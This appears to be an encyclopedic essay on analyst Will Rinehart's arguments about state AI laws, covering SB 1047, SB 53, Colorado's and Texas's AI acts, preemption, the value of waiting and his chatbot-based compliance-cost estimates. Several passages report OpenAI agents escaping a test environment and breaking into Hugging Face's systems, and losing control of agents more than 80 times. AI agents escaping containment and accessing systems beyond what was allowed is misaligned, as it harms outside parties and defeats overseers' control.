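# Will Rinehart on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

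## Will Rinehart and California's SB 1047

Will Rinehart is an American technology-policy analyst and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. *William Rinehart*, a biography from the International Center for Law & Economics, where he once directed operations, describes his field as the political economy of technology and innovation. It lists earlier jobs at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, the American Action Forum and TechFreedom. Much of his work on AI law appeared in Techne, a newsletter of the online magazine *The Dispatch*. He also writes his own newsletter, Exformation. Reletter's directory entry *Exformation* still listed him at AEI in spring 2026. AEI takes no institutional positions, so his arguments are his own.

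State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Rinehart writes mostly about two kinds. Frontier-model bills put duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, usually identified by the computing power or money used to train them. High-risk bills regulate AI by its use, covering systems that make or support consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's access to work, credit, housing, care or similar goods. They usually bind the deployer (the business using the system) as well as the developer. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) made the same distinction between California's SB 1047, which sorted models by their complexity, and Colorado's AI Act, which regulates AI by sector or application.

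Both kinds of bill raise the question of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can therefore displace state rules when it legislates, but it does not have to, as the law professor Elizabeth Joh explained in 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9*. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when California took up SB 1047 in 2024.

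### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

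The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the figure President Biden had used in his 2023 executive order on AI. Rinehart's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), published that May, cites estimates of about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, so existing models were below the threshold and the next generation would probably exceed it. The May text also covered any model trained with enough computing power to match such a model on common benchmarks. Rinehart expected this clause to cover small, efficient models such as Microsoft's. His reading is debatable, since the clause depended on computing power and not on benchmark scores alone. But better training methods would have reduced the computing power needed each year, and the clause he quoted set no minimum. Legislators removed the clause. According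 to Foley & Lardner, the July 3 version covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that it would review every year. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards against them in place. The developer also had to report safety incidents, within 72 hours according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who might be training a covered model. The May draft set the fine at 10 percent of the training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one, which comes to $10 million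 and then $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The state's attorney general could also ask a judge to have the model deleted.

In September, after the bill passed, Rinehart wrote in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024) that ten major revisions had left its core the same. He mentioned the $100 million test, a new power for a state agency to designate costly models, and the removal of a section on the pricing of computing power. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) and Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), both from the same month, describe much more substantial changes.

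| | Earlier drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division with broad powers | A nine-member board; the attorney general enforces |
| When the attorney general could sue | For negligent safety practices, before any harm | Once critical harm had happened or was imminent |
| Shutdown duty | Unclear for models already released to the public | Only models the developer controls |
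| Lying in safety filings | Perjury | Ordinary civil liability |

As Rinehart wrote, the list of duties stayed much the same, but the state's power to enforce them shrank. That matters for one of his September arguments. He warned that an ambitious agency can stretch a statute well past its purpose, citing the Federal Communications Commission's two decades in court and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco as a drug. The May bill included such an agency. By September the legislature had dropped it, leaving a board that issued guidance and an attorney general who mostly had to wait for harm before acting.

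### Code as speech

Rinehart's most frequent objection was constitutional. He set it out most fully in March 2024, in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, an article about a proposed six-month halt to the training of the largest models. Lower courts have held that software is a kind of speech, and the First Amendment restricts how government may regulate speech. A law that limits what a developer may train, or requires it to build an off switch, therefore has to survive a constitutional test. The argument relies on two cases from the 1990s fight over encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a mathematician challenged export controls on his encryption software, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange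 ideas.

Neither case supports his argument as fully as he needs. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, and in it the judges had declined to hold that all software is expressive. *Junger* is still good law, but the Sixth Circuit also said that judges must consider what code does when it runs. It called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than it has to. The Second Circuit took the same approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because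 the order targeted the program's function.

An off switch is about function too. A court applying these cases would probably have asked whether preventing mass casualties is an important interest, which is easy to answer, and whether the mandate was broader than necessary, which is harder. Rinehart's argument is stronger against other parts of the bill. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download looks much more like Bernstein publishing his code, and a duty of reasonable care might have discouraged it. The duty to publish a safety protocol raises the separate problem of compelled speech. On September 4, 2024, five days before Rinehart's second article on the bill, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. Engineering safeguards are less contentious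 to report on, but a challenger would have cited the case.

His confidence also grew faster than his evidence. In March he wrote that precedent "might restrict" a law, and acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never ruled on the matter. By May he considered much of SB 1047 "probably illegal". In August he expected the whole bill to fail in court. He had added the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate trade, but didn't say how it applied. He still cited the same cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

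His claim that the customer-identification rule broke the federal Stored Communications Act has less support. It rests on a remark by the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, and Rinehart adds that government generally needs a subpoena or court order to get such information. That describes the Act fairly, but the Act restricts what providers give the government and does not stop them from asking who their customers are. Any conflict would come from a duty to give officials those records on request, which a legislature could fix by requiring a subpoena.

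Rinehart is more persuasive when he argues that AI safety advocates were overlooking the First Amendment. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, from August 2024, he described about a dozen meetings with these advocates, many close to the effective altruism movement. Only one of them knew about the First Amendment problem, and that person had learned of it from Rinehart's own article. He had earlier searched for the main cases on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where much of the safety community debates, and found nothing. A dozen meetings is a small sample, but the Brookings defense of the bill also never mentions the First Amendment, though it discusses the disputed provisions in some detail.

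The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, had wondered why its pricing section banned price discrimination in computing power that was already unlawful. Rinehart read the section as a lawyer would and recognized the beginnings of rate regulation, which the telecommunications industry had fought over for decades.

### What reasonable care would cost

The final bill told developers to take "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risks". Rinehart considers such standards notoriously hard to define, and to show where they might lead he relayed a reader's comment from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The comment uses the Learned Hand formula, a test for negligence named after the judge who proposed it. A precaution is obligatory if its burden B is less than the probability P of the accident it would prevent times the loss L:

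B < P × L

If an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 trillion. The commenter concluded that the law would demand any precaution costing less than that. Rinehart agreed that this was absurd and blamed the attempt to write such ideas into law.

The absurd result comes from the choice of P. A precaution is worth the loss it averts, so P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability of disaster. Only a measure that removed the entire 10 percent risk would justify spending $10 trillion. One that cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent would justify at most $10 billion (0.0001 × $100 trillion). A reduction of one in a million would justify at most $100 million, about the training cost of the cheapest covered model. For a smaller harm in the bill, such as a $500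 million cyberattack, lowering the chance by one percentage point is worth $5 million.

So the formula does not require unlimited spending. Rinehart could have made a stronger objection, which is that the ceiling moves from $100 million to $10 billion depending on a change in probability that nobody knows how to measure, and a company's lawyers would have to pick a number. The commenter conceded that a court would never hear the extinction case, because nobody would be left to sue.

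Brookings answers that reasonable care has centuries of precedent and that tort law already imposes it on AI developers, so the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. Other opponents had claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use, but the earlier standard, reasonable assurance, expressly did not mean certainty. An honest mistake could not have been perjury, which requires a willful lie, and developers below the cost thresholds had essentially no duties. These corrections apply more to Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li than to Rinehart, who made none of those claims in his two articles on the bill. He did list a "killswitch" in September without saying that it applied only to models under the developer's control.

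On reasonableness itself I doubt he would be moved, and he need not be.

The precedents concern cars, drugs and factories, and Brookings concedes that industry practice for finding dangerous capabilities is still developing. Rinehart asked readers to imagine the bill being applied by "an overly compliant legal counsel", who will spend money and delay products long before any judge rules.

### Doubts about the danger

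SB 1047 was based on the assumption that the next models could be dangerous, which Rinehart called highly contested. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* gives his reasons. Nearly everyone he met was motivated mainly by existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent. Many of them assumed that rapid progress from human-level to far superhuman AI would make catastrophe likely, but he did not see why it would. He agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism" because every specific scenario for the distant future is improbable. He also cited the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's point that a probability of doom is meaningless without a definition of doom.

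Rinehart goes further and argues for accepting more risk. He grants that precaution keeps options open, but argues that delay means giving up growth and longer lives. He writes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should be willing to bear "even large existential risks".

That is a much bigger claim than agnosticism, and it is hard to reconcile with it. Someone who thinks every specific forecast is improbable should be as wary of forecasts of falling mortality as of forecasts of doom. He gives no figure for the lives saved or for the risk he would accept, and the trade looks worse if we count future generations, since extinction takes their lives too.

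The danger was contested, as Rinehart wrote, but much of the dispute was about harms well short of extinction. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still worry about a $500 million cyberattack, which the bill counted as a critical harm. Kohler reports that Anthropic, an AI company the bill would have regulated, expected the potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill, while Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support its requirements.

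In May Rinehart had endorsed the policy writer Dean Ball's description of the bill's autonomous lawbreaking models and escaping model weights as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED that people were already attempting such harms and that the question was whether AI would make them easier. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was not a mass-casualty event, but it means that a model breaking the law on its own can no longer be called science fiction.

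Rinehart's more recent writing takes the technical problem more seriously. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, from April 2026, he argues that competition has pushed companies to build better tools for making models behave as intended. His main evidence is that scores improved over 2025 on Petri, an automated auditor that puts models through long scenarios to draw out deception or sabotage. He borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that societies find safety more by trial and correction than by prediction. He concedes that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. That concession matters for SB 1047 because the bill was aimed at errors that might not be survivable, and trial and correction works only when errors are survivable.

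### The veto and SB 53

Rinehart's last objection, which he made in September, was that if these models were as dangerous as some people claimed, they were a matter for the federal government. OpenAI said much the same about the bill's national security risks. Wiener did not really disagree. He said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his own, so the dispute was over what a state should do while Congress did nothing. Rinehart's position also has an internal difficulty. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as California, so if an off-switch mandate is unconstitutional as a state law, it is also unconstitutional as a federal one.

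Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for reasons that overlap only a little with Rinehart's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill sorted models by cost and size and ignored how people used them. It would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial and none on a small, specialized model that was just as dangerous as a large one, and it might give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, a position close to Rinehart's. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in national security risks from AI. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. His objection that the bill ignored use, if followed through, leads toward laws like Colorado's,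 which Rinehart also opposes.

Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around its recommendations. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the result much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The bill relied on transparency. The committee noted, for instance, that the July draft required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down but did not require them to be able to. SB 53 also left out SB 1047's liability for developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must now write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

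Rinehart does not seem to have published a view of SB 53. The closest is his complaint of "regulatory theater" about New York's similar RAISE Act, which he repeated in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025). Several of his objections to SB 1047 largely do not apply to SB 53, which does not require an off switch or make developers liable under a broad duty of reasonable care. The compelled-speech problem remains, and it becomes more important when a law mostly requires disclosure. So does the opposite worry, that the disclosure rules are too weak. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which discusses the Hugging Face break-in, warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events.

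## Colorado's AI Act and the similar bills in Texas and Virginia

When Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI, Colorado already had a law built around use. Governor Jared Polis had signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, traced the act's framework to a Connecticut bill. Legislators in Texas and Virginia soon proposed their own versions.

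Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a consequential decision, so the software was high-risk if it made the decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. The developer and the employer, as deployer, each had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act's definition, which the software trade group BSA (2024) reproduced in its proposed edits, covers "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of traits such as age, race or disability. Because the definition includes "impact", a tool that marked down older applicants by accident could still count. The word "unlawful" limits the definition to outcomes that other laws already forbid, so Colorado mostly added a duty to look for them.

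The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required the developer to give the employer a statement about the system. If the developer did this and met the other listed requirements, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. The employer had to run a risk-management program, review the system every year and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, how it might discriminate and what the employer was doing about it. The employer also had to tell applicants about the software before the decision and give those it rejected reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

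### Two years of second thoughts

Polis signed the Act with "reservations" about its potential "to tamper innovation and deter competition", according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, warned that a state-by-state patchwork would make it hard to build a strong technology sector. In May 2025 they, Senator Michael Bennet and other leading Colorado Democrats asked the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027.

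The legislature failed to postpone the law that spring. According to Complete Colorado (2025), Representative William Lindstedt offered a last-minute amendment to delay it, and Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Act's sponsors, talked until the session ended at midnight. Polis called a special session in August, and lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, bringing six constitutional claims. Among other things, it challenged the Act's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI said wrote discrimination into law. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of all three parties. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the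 order.

By then a working group that Polis had set up was circulating a replacement. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the Act on May 14, 2026, before the Act had taken effect, and the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
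| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | On developers and deployers | None |
| Risk program and impact assessment | Required of deployers | None |
| Notice before the decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice will do |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction, appeal to a human | Explanation within 30 days, correction, human review in some cases |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

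The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, regrets most of the changes. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that many of the industries likely to automate such decisions are exempt. The new law is still broad in other ways. It has no exemption for small organizations, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026), and it can cover tools that only guide or assist a decision. If a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended.

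Which software the successor law covers depends on what "materially influences" means. The statute requires more than a trivial effect on the outcome. More than two years after Polis signed the first law, Weiser's office asked the public to comment on a low and a high threshold for that effect, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

Both sides criticized the draft rules that followed. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Weiser's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC told the October hearing that many of the drafts would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

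The April court order gives businesses one binding protection, and it also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. It bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and the docket showed none by mid-November. Unless the court moves very quickly, nobody will be able to enforce SB 26-189 for a while after it takes effect on January 1.

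### What Rinehart attacked in Texas and Virginia

Rinehart appears never to have written at length about Colorado's AI Act. His main comment is in *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), where he takes the lawmakers' second thoughts as a sign of bad drafting. He also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, mocking a clause under which calculators and spellcheckers don't count as AI unless they become a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

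The clause is clumsy, but it follows from regulating how tools are used. A spreadsheet that scores prospective tenants can deny people housing as effectively as a neural network can, and if the law exempted tools by name, companies would have a reason to rename theirs.

Rinehart makes a fuller argument in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (February 2025). State legislators had introduced 636 AI bills in 2024, by MultiState's count, and 444 were already pending in 2025. Rinehart picked out two that he thought other states might copy, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) and Virginia's HB 2094.

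TRAIGA as filed went further than Colorado's act. It put a duty of reasonable care on distributors of AI systems as well as developers and deployers. It banned some uses outright, including systems that identify human emotions, and let private parties sue over banned systems. It also created a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council with power to issue binding rules on "ethical" AI, which Rinehart thought gave unelected officials carte blanche. He cited Dean Ball's count of three kinds of compliance document. Companies would have to update all three after any substantial modification, and developers of frontier language models modify their models almost monthly. Deployers would also need a separate impact assessment for each use.

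Rinehart objected that Virginia's HB 2094 rested on terms such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factors" that courts would have to define. Colorado's later trouble with "materially influences" suggests that he was right to worry and that rewording the test does not solve the problem.

Rinehart overstated the cost of the EU's AI Act, which he considered the model for TRAIGA. He wrote that it "is known to add 17 percent to the total cost of AI deployment". The figure originated in a 2021 study for the European Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The researchers later explained that it applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that start with none of the required practices. A bank that already documents and tests its credit models would pay less, and the figure does not apply to most AI systems. Rinehart could fairly have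 cited 17 percent as a worst case for the kind of system TRAIGA regulated.

Neither bill became law in the form Rinehart opposed. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed a new version of TRAIGA on March 14, less than six weeks after Rinehart's article, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* calls it "a significant departure" from the original. The enacted law, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, to impair constitutional rights or to incite harm or crime. It also lets companies test systems in a "sandbox" for 36 months with some legal protection.

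*Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted* (2025) reports that the council survived but can no longer write binding rules. Most of the other provisions Rinehart objected to were also cut back. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) argue that the law bans only a few intentional harms but widens the attorney general's power to investigate, so many private companies may face review. The intent standard also excludes the employer in the example above, so Texas's AI law doesn't help older applicants if a ranking tool marks them down unintentionally.

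### Relying on the law that exists

Rinehart would answer that those applicants already have a remedy, since age discrimination was illegal before employers automated hiring. He advises legislators to address harms that have actually happened, to use existing law and fill its gaps, with new statutes if needed, and not to give the work to a new agency. He endorsed the analyst Adam Thierer's suggestion that Virginia pass two narrower bills instead of HB 2094, one to fund work against AI fraud and one to require labels on AI-generated content. The second is an AI-specific mandate, so he objects to broad AI laws but not to all AI laws.

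Rinehart gives three examples of existing law being applied to AI. In 2024, the Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory explaining that the state's consumer protection law already applies to AI. Rinehart also cites what he calls a Justice Department victory over Meta for bias in the delivery of housing ads, and the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. He writes that the last two cases confirmed that anti-discrimination law covers AI.

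The Meta and Rite Aid cases confirm somewhat less than Rinehart claims. Both ended in settlements, which bind only the company that signs and set no precedent. The FTC brought the Rite Aid case under its general power over unfair business practices, not under civil rights law. That still helps Rinehart, because the agency applied an old, flexible statute to a new technology. But enforcement depends on who is in office. The Justice Department brought the Meta case in 2022, but in 2026 it joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law, arguing that the law forced companies to adjust their systems by demographic group whenever outputs showed disparities.

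Detecting discrimination is a harder problem. Reporters exposed both practices years before the government acted. ProPublica wrote about discriminatory ad targeting on Facebook in 2016, and Reuters wrote about Rite Aid's cameras in 2020. An applicant rejected by a landlord's software usually learns only that they were rejected. To bring a claim under existing law, the applicant has to suspect that software was involved, find out what it weighed and show that it treats a group worse, but the landlord or the vendor holds the evidence for each step. This is the best reason for the laws that EPIC defends. People who receive a notice learn that there is something to challenge, and a company doing an impact assessment has to look for patterns that no single applicant could see. The difficulty of detection also weakens Rinehart's advice to wait for actual harms, because harms that nobody can detect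 won't be counted.

EPIC complains that Colorado did not go far enough. People will now learn that a system was used against them, but they cannot sue under the law, and companies no longer have to test for bias.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, is a bigger test of what existing law can do. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. California wrote neither with AI in mind. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. If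 a court agrees, the state could win penalties and an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, without a law like SB 1047.

So far that favors Rinehart, but other parts of the complaint do not. California sued about four months after the attack, and it says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The company also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Existing law let the state sue but was much less useful for finding out what had happened, and it is no clearer than the statutes Rinehart dislikes. He objected to "substantial factor" because courts would have to define it, but "unfair" and "nuisance" are at least as open-ended.

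### The value of waiting

Rinehart's most original argument against these bills uses the financial concept of a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. *The Value of Waiting* (2025) applies this idea to legislatures. A state that waits can still regulate later, when it knows more. Passing a law uses up that option, so the law's benefits should exceed its costs by at least the value of waiting.

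A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Say a rule costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Acting now yields, on average,

½ × 180 + ½ × 40 − 100 = 10

That looks like a good rule. Now suppose the legislature waits a year, learns which case it is in, and passes the rule only if it is worth 180. Half the time it gains 80 and half the time it does nothing. At a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting is worth

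(½ × 80) ÷ 1.05 ≈ 38

Waiting is worth about 28 more than adopting the rule now, even though the rule already passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The entire gain comes from avoiding the rule if it turns out to be worth only 40.

But this calculation leaves out the harm that the rule would have prevented during the year. If that harm averages more than 28, the legislature should act now. Suppose a year without the rule causes 60 in harm in the case where the rule is badly needed, and none in the other. The average loss is then 30, so waiting is worth only 8, which is less than acting is worth. The loss from waiting shrinks if courts can compensate people afterwards, but it may not if the harm is irreversible, as when someone misses a medical treatment because software ranked them too low.

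Environmental lawyers use the same theory, often to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, Livermore (2013) argues that governments should count the value of waiting before they allow offshore drilling. In that case, the industry takes the irreversible step. Rinehart counts the option that a legislature gives up by regulating, but a society can also give up options by letting companies deploy a system widely before anyone understands it.

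The possibility of repeal also reduces the advantage of waiting. Suppose the legislature passes the rule now and repeals it after a year if it proves to be worth only 40, by which time companies have spent 20 of the 100. Even if the rule did no good in that year, acting now is worth 30 (half of 80, minus half of 20), and the advantage of waiting falls from 28 to 8. Colorado's legislature did remove the most expensive duties before they applied, but this took two years, a failed session and a federal lawsuit, and in the meantime companies had to prepare for a law that might not take effect.

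Rinehart acknowledges that last cost. When a legislature keeps the option to regulate later, companies face uncertainty, which is why large technology firms often ask for federal rules. He thinks rushed state laws would be worse. In the example, he would be wrong if a year of uncertainty cost businesses more than 28.

The argument also assumes that the legislature learns something while it waits. If it knows no more after a year, waiting is worth 10 ÷ 1.05, or about 9.5, which is slightly less than acting now. The legislature may well learn nothing about software that turns people down without telling them. Rinehart writes that with existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. The same reasoning applies to hiring and housing, where it supports the notices that Colorado kept and perhaps the impact assessments that it dropped.

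## His estimates of what state AI rules would cost

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on what a rule costs. The example above assumed a cost of 100, but Rinehart has also tried to find real figures. In March 2025, for *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would spend on new rules. He used similar methods on New York's RAISE Act that June and on a California bill, AB 1018, in September.

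He collects estimated hours for the first year and for each later year, then multiplies them by hourly wages to get a cost per firm. Multiplying by the number of firms gives a cost for the economy. Finally he adds up ten years of costs, discounting at 2 percent a year because money spent later is worth less today. If F is the first year's cost and A is the cost of each later year, the total is

F + A/1.02 + A/1.02² + … + A/1.02⁹ ≈ F + 8.16 × A

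Only the source of the hours is unusual. Government economists normally get them by asking people in the industry, or by guessing.

### California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule

Rinehart began with rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed in 2024. They required some businesses to write risk assessments, which weigh the benefits of using personal information against the risks to privacy. Businesses that used automated technology for significant decisions had to notify people and let them opt out. Rinehart chose these rules because Colorado's AI Act had similar duties.

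*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, by the agency's economists Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), estimates that the first risk assessment would take 120 hours, based on conversations with industry sources. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, that would cost each business $6,768. For automated decisions, the economists assumed that a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 days.

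The federal rule came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wanted quarterly reports from developers of the most advanced models and owners of the largest computing clusters.

| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 (with Grok) | 150–240 (with Claude) |
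| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs and that the official estimates were probably all too low. ChatGPT's first-year answers don't fit that conclusion. They fall on both sides of the official figure for risk assessments and are mostly or entirely below it for the other two rules. By September he described the March results more modestly, saying that the chatbots were usually close to the official estimates for the first year and higher for later years.

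The federal comparison also depends on how many companies share the work. The bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies, and Rinehart divided by 15. With five companies, the official figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate. *AI 2027*, a From the New World essay skeptical of AI safety regulation, cites the highest estimate, 1,140 hours, as something Rinehart "found" about existing AI regulations, but that figure was one chatbot's answer about a proposed rule.

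A more basic problem with the risk-assessment comparison is that the estimates may cover different work. Behnke and colleagues counted only the work that the new rules would add. They wrote that a complete assessment usually takes months and several employees, but that existing law already required businesses to gather most of the information. Rinehart asked the chatbots how long compliance would take. If Claude and Grok estimated the whole job, 400 to 580 hours is ten to fifteen weeks of one person's time, which fits the official description quite well.

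Rinehart's case is stronger for later years. The official economists assumed that costs would fall to between 15 and 30 percent of the first year's. They took that ratio from security audits, where recertification is cheaper than the first audit, and had little evidence that it applied to automated decisions. They also made no assumption about how many risk assessments each business would need, and a company that uses personal data in several risky ways may need several.

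His evidence of a general bias toward low estimates is weaker. He cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. California's economists have also produced large estimates. David Roland-Holst, who co-wrote the 2024 assessment, was also lead author on a 2019 assessment that put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy act at about $55 billion, as O'Keefe and Frazier note in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

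### A tenfold gap in the totals

Rinehart's ten-year totals do not follow from his inputs. The official figures for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. With those figures, the formula above gives a ten-year total of $0.46 billion to $0.71 billion, but he reports $4 billion to $7 billion.

| Ten-year cost | Total from the formula | Rinehart's total |
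|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official figures | $0.46–0.71 billion | $4–7 billion |
| Automated decisions, official figures | $1.9–2.9 billion | $18–28 billion |
| Risk assessments, Claude's and Grok's hours, all 52,326 businesses | $4.8–7.5 billion | $47–74 billion |

No choice of discount rate explains the gap. Without discounting, ten years of risk assessments cost at most $765 million. If businesses paid the higher annual amount forever, the present value at a 2 percent discount rate would be only $3.3 billion. The ratio is close to ten in every row, so a single error probably explains all three, though Rinehart does not show the step where it could have happened.

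In the official estimate, Behnke and colleagues expected the entire package, including cybersecurity audits, to cost an average of $1 billion a year for ten years. Risk assessments and automated decisions made up about 30 percent of the first-year cost. Rinehart's totals for those two parts come to at least $22 billion, more than twice the official ten-year cost of the entire package.

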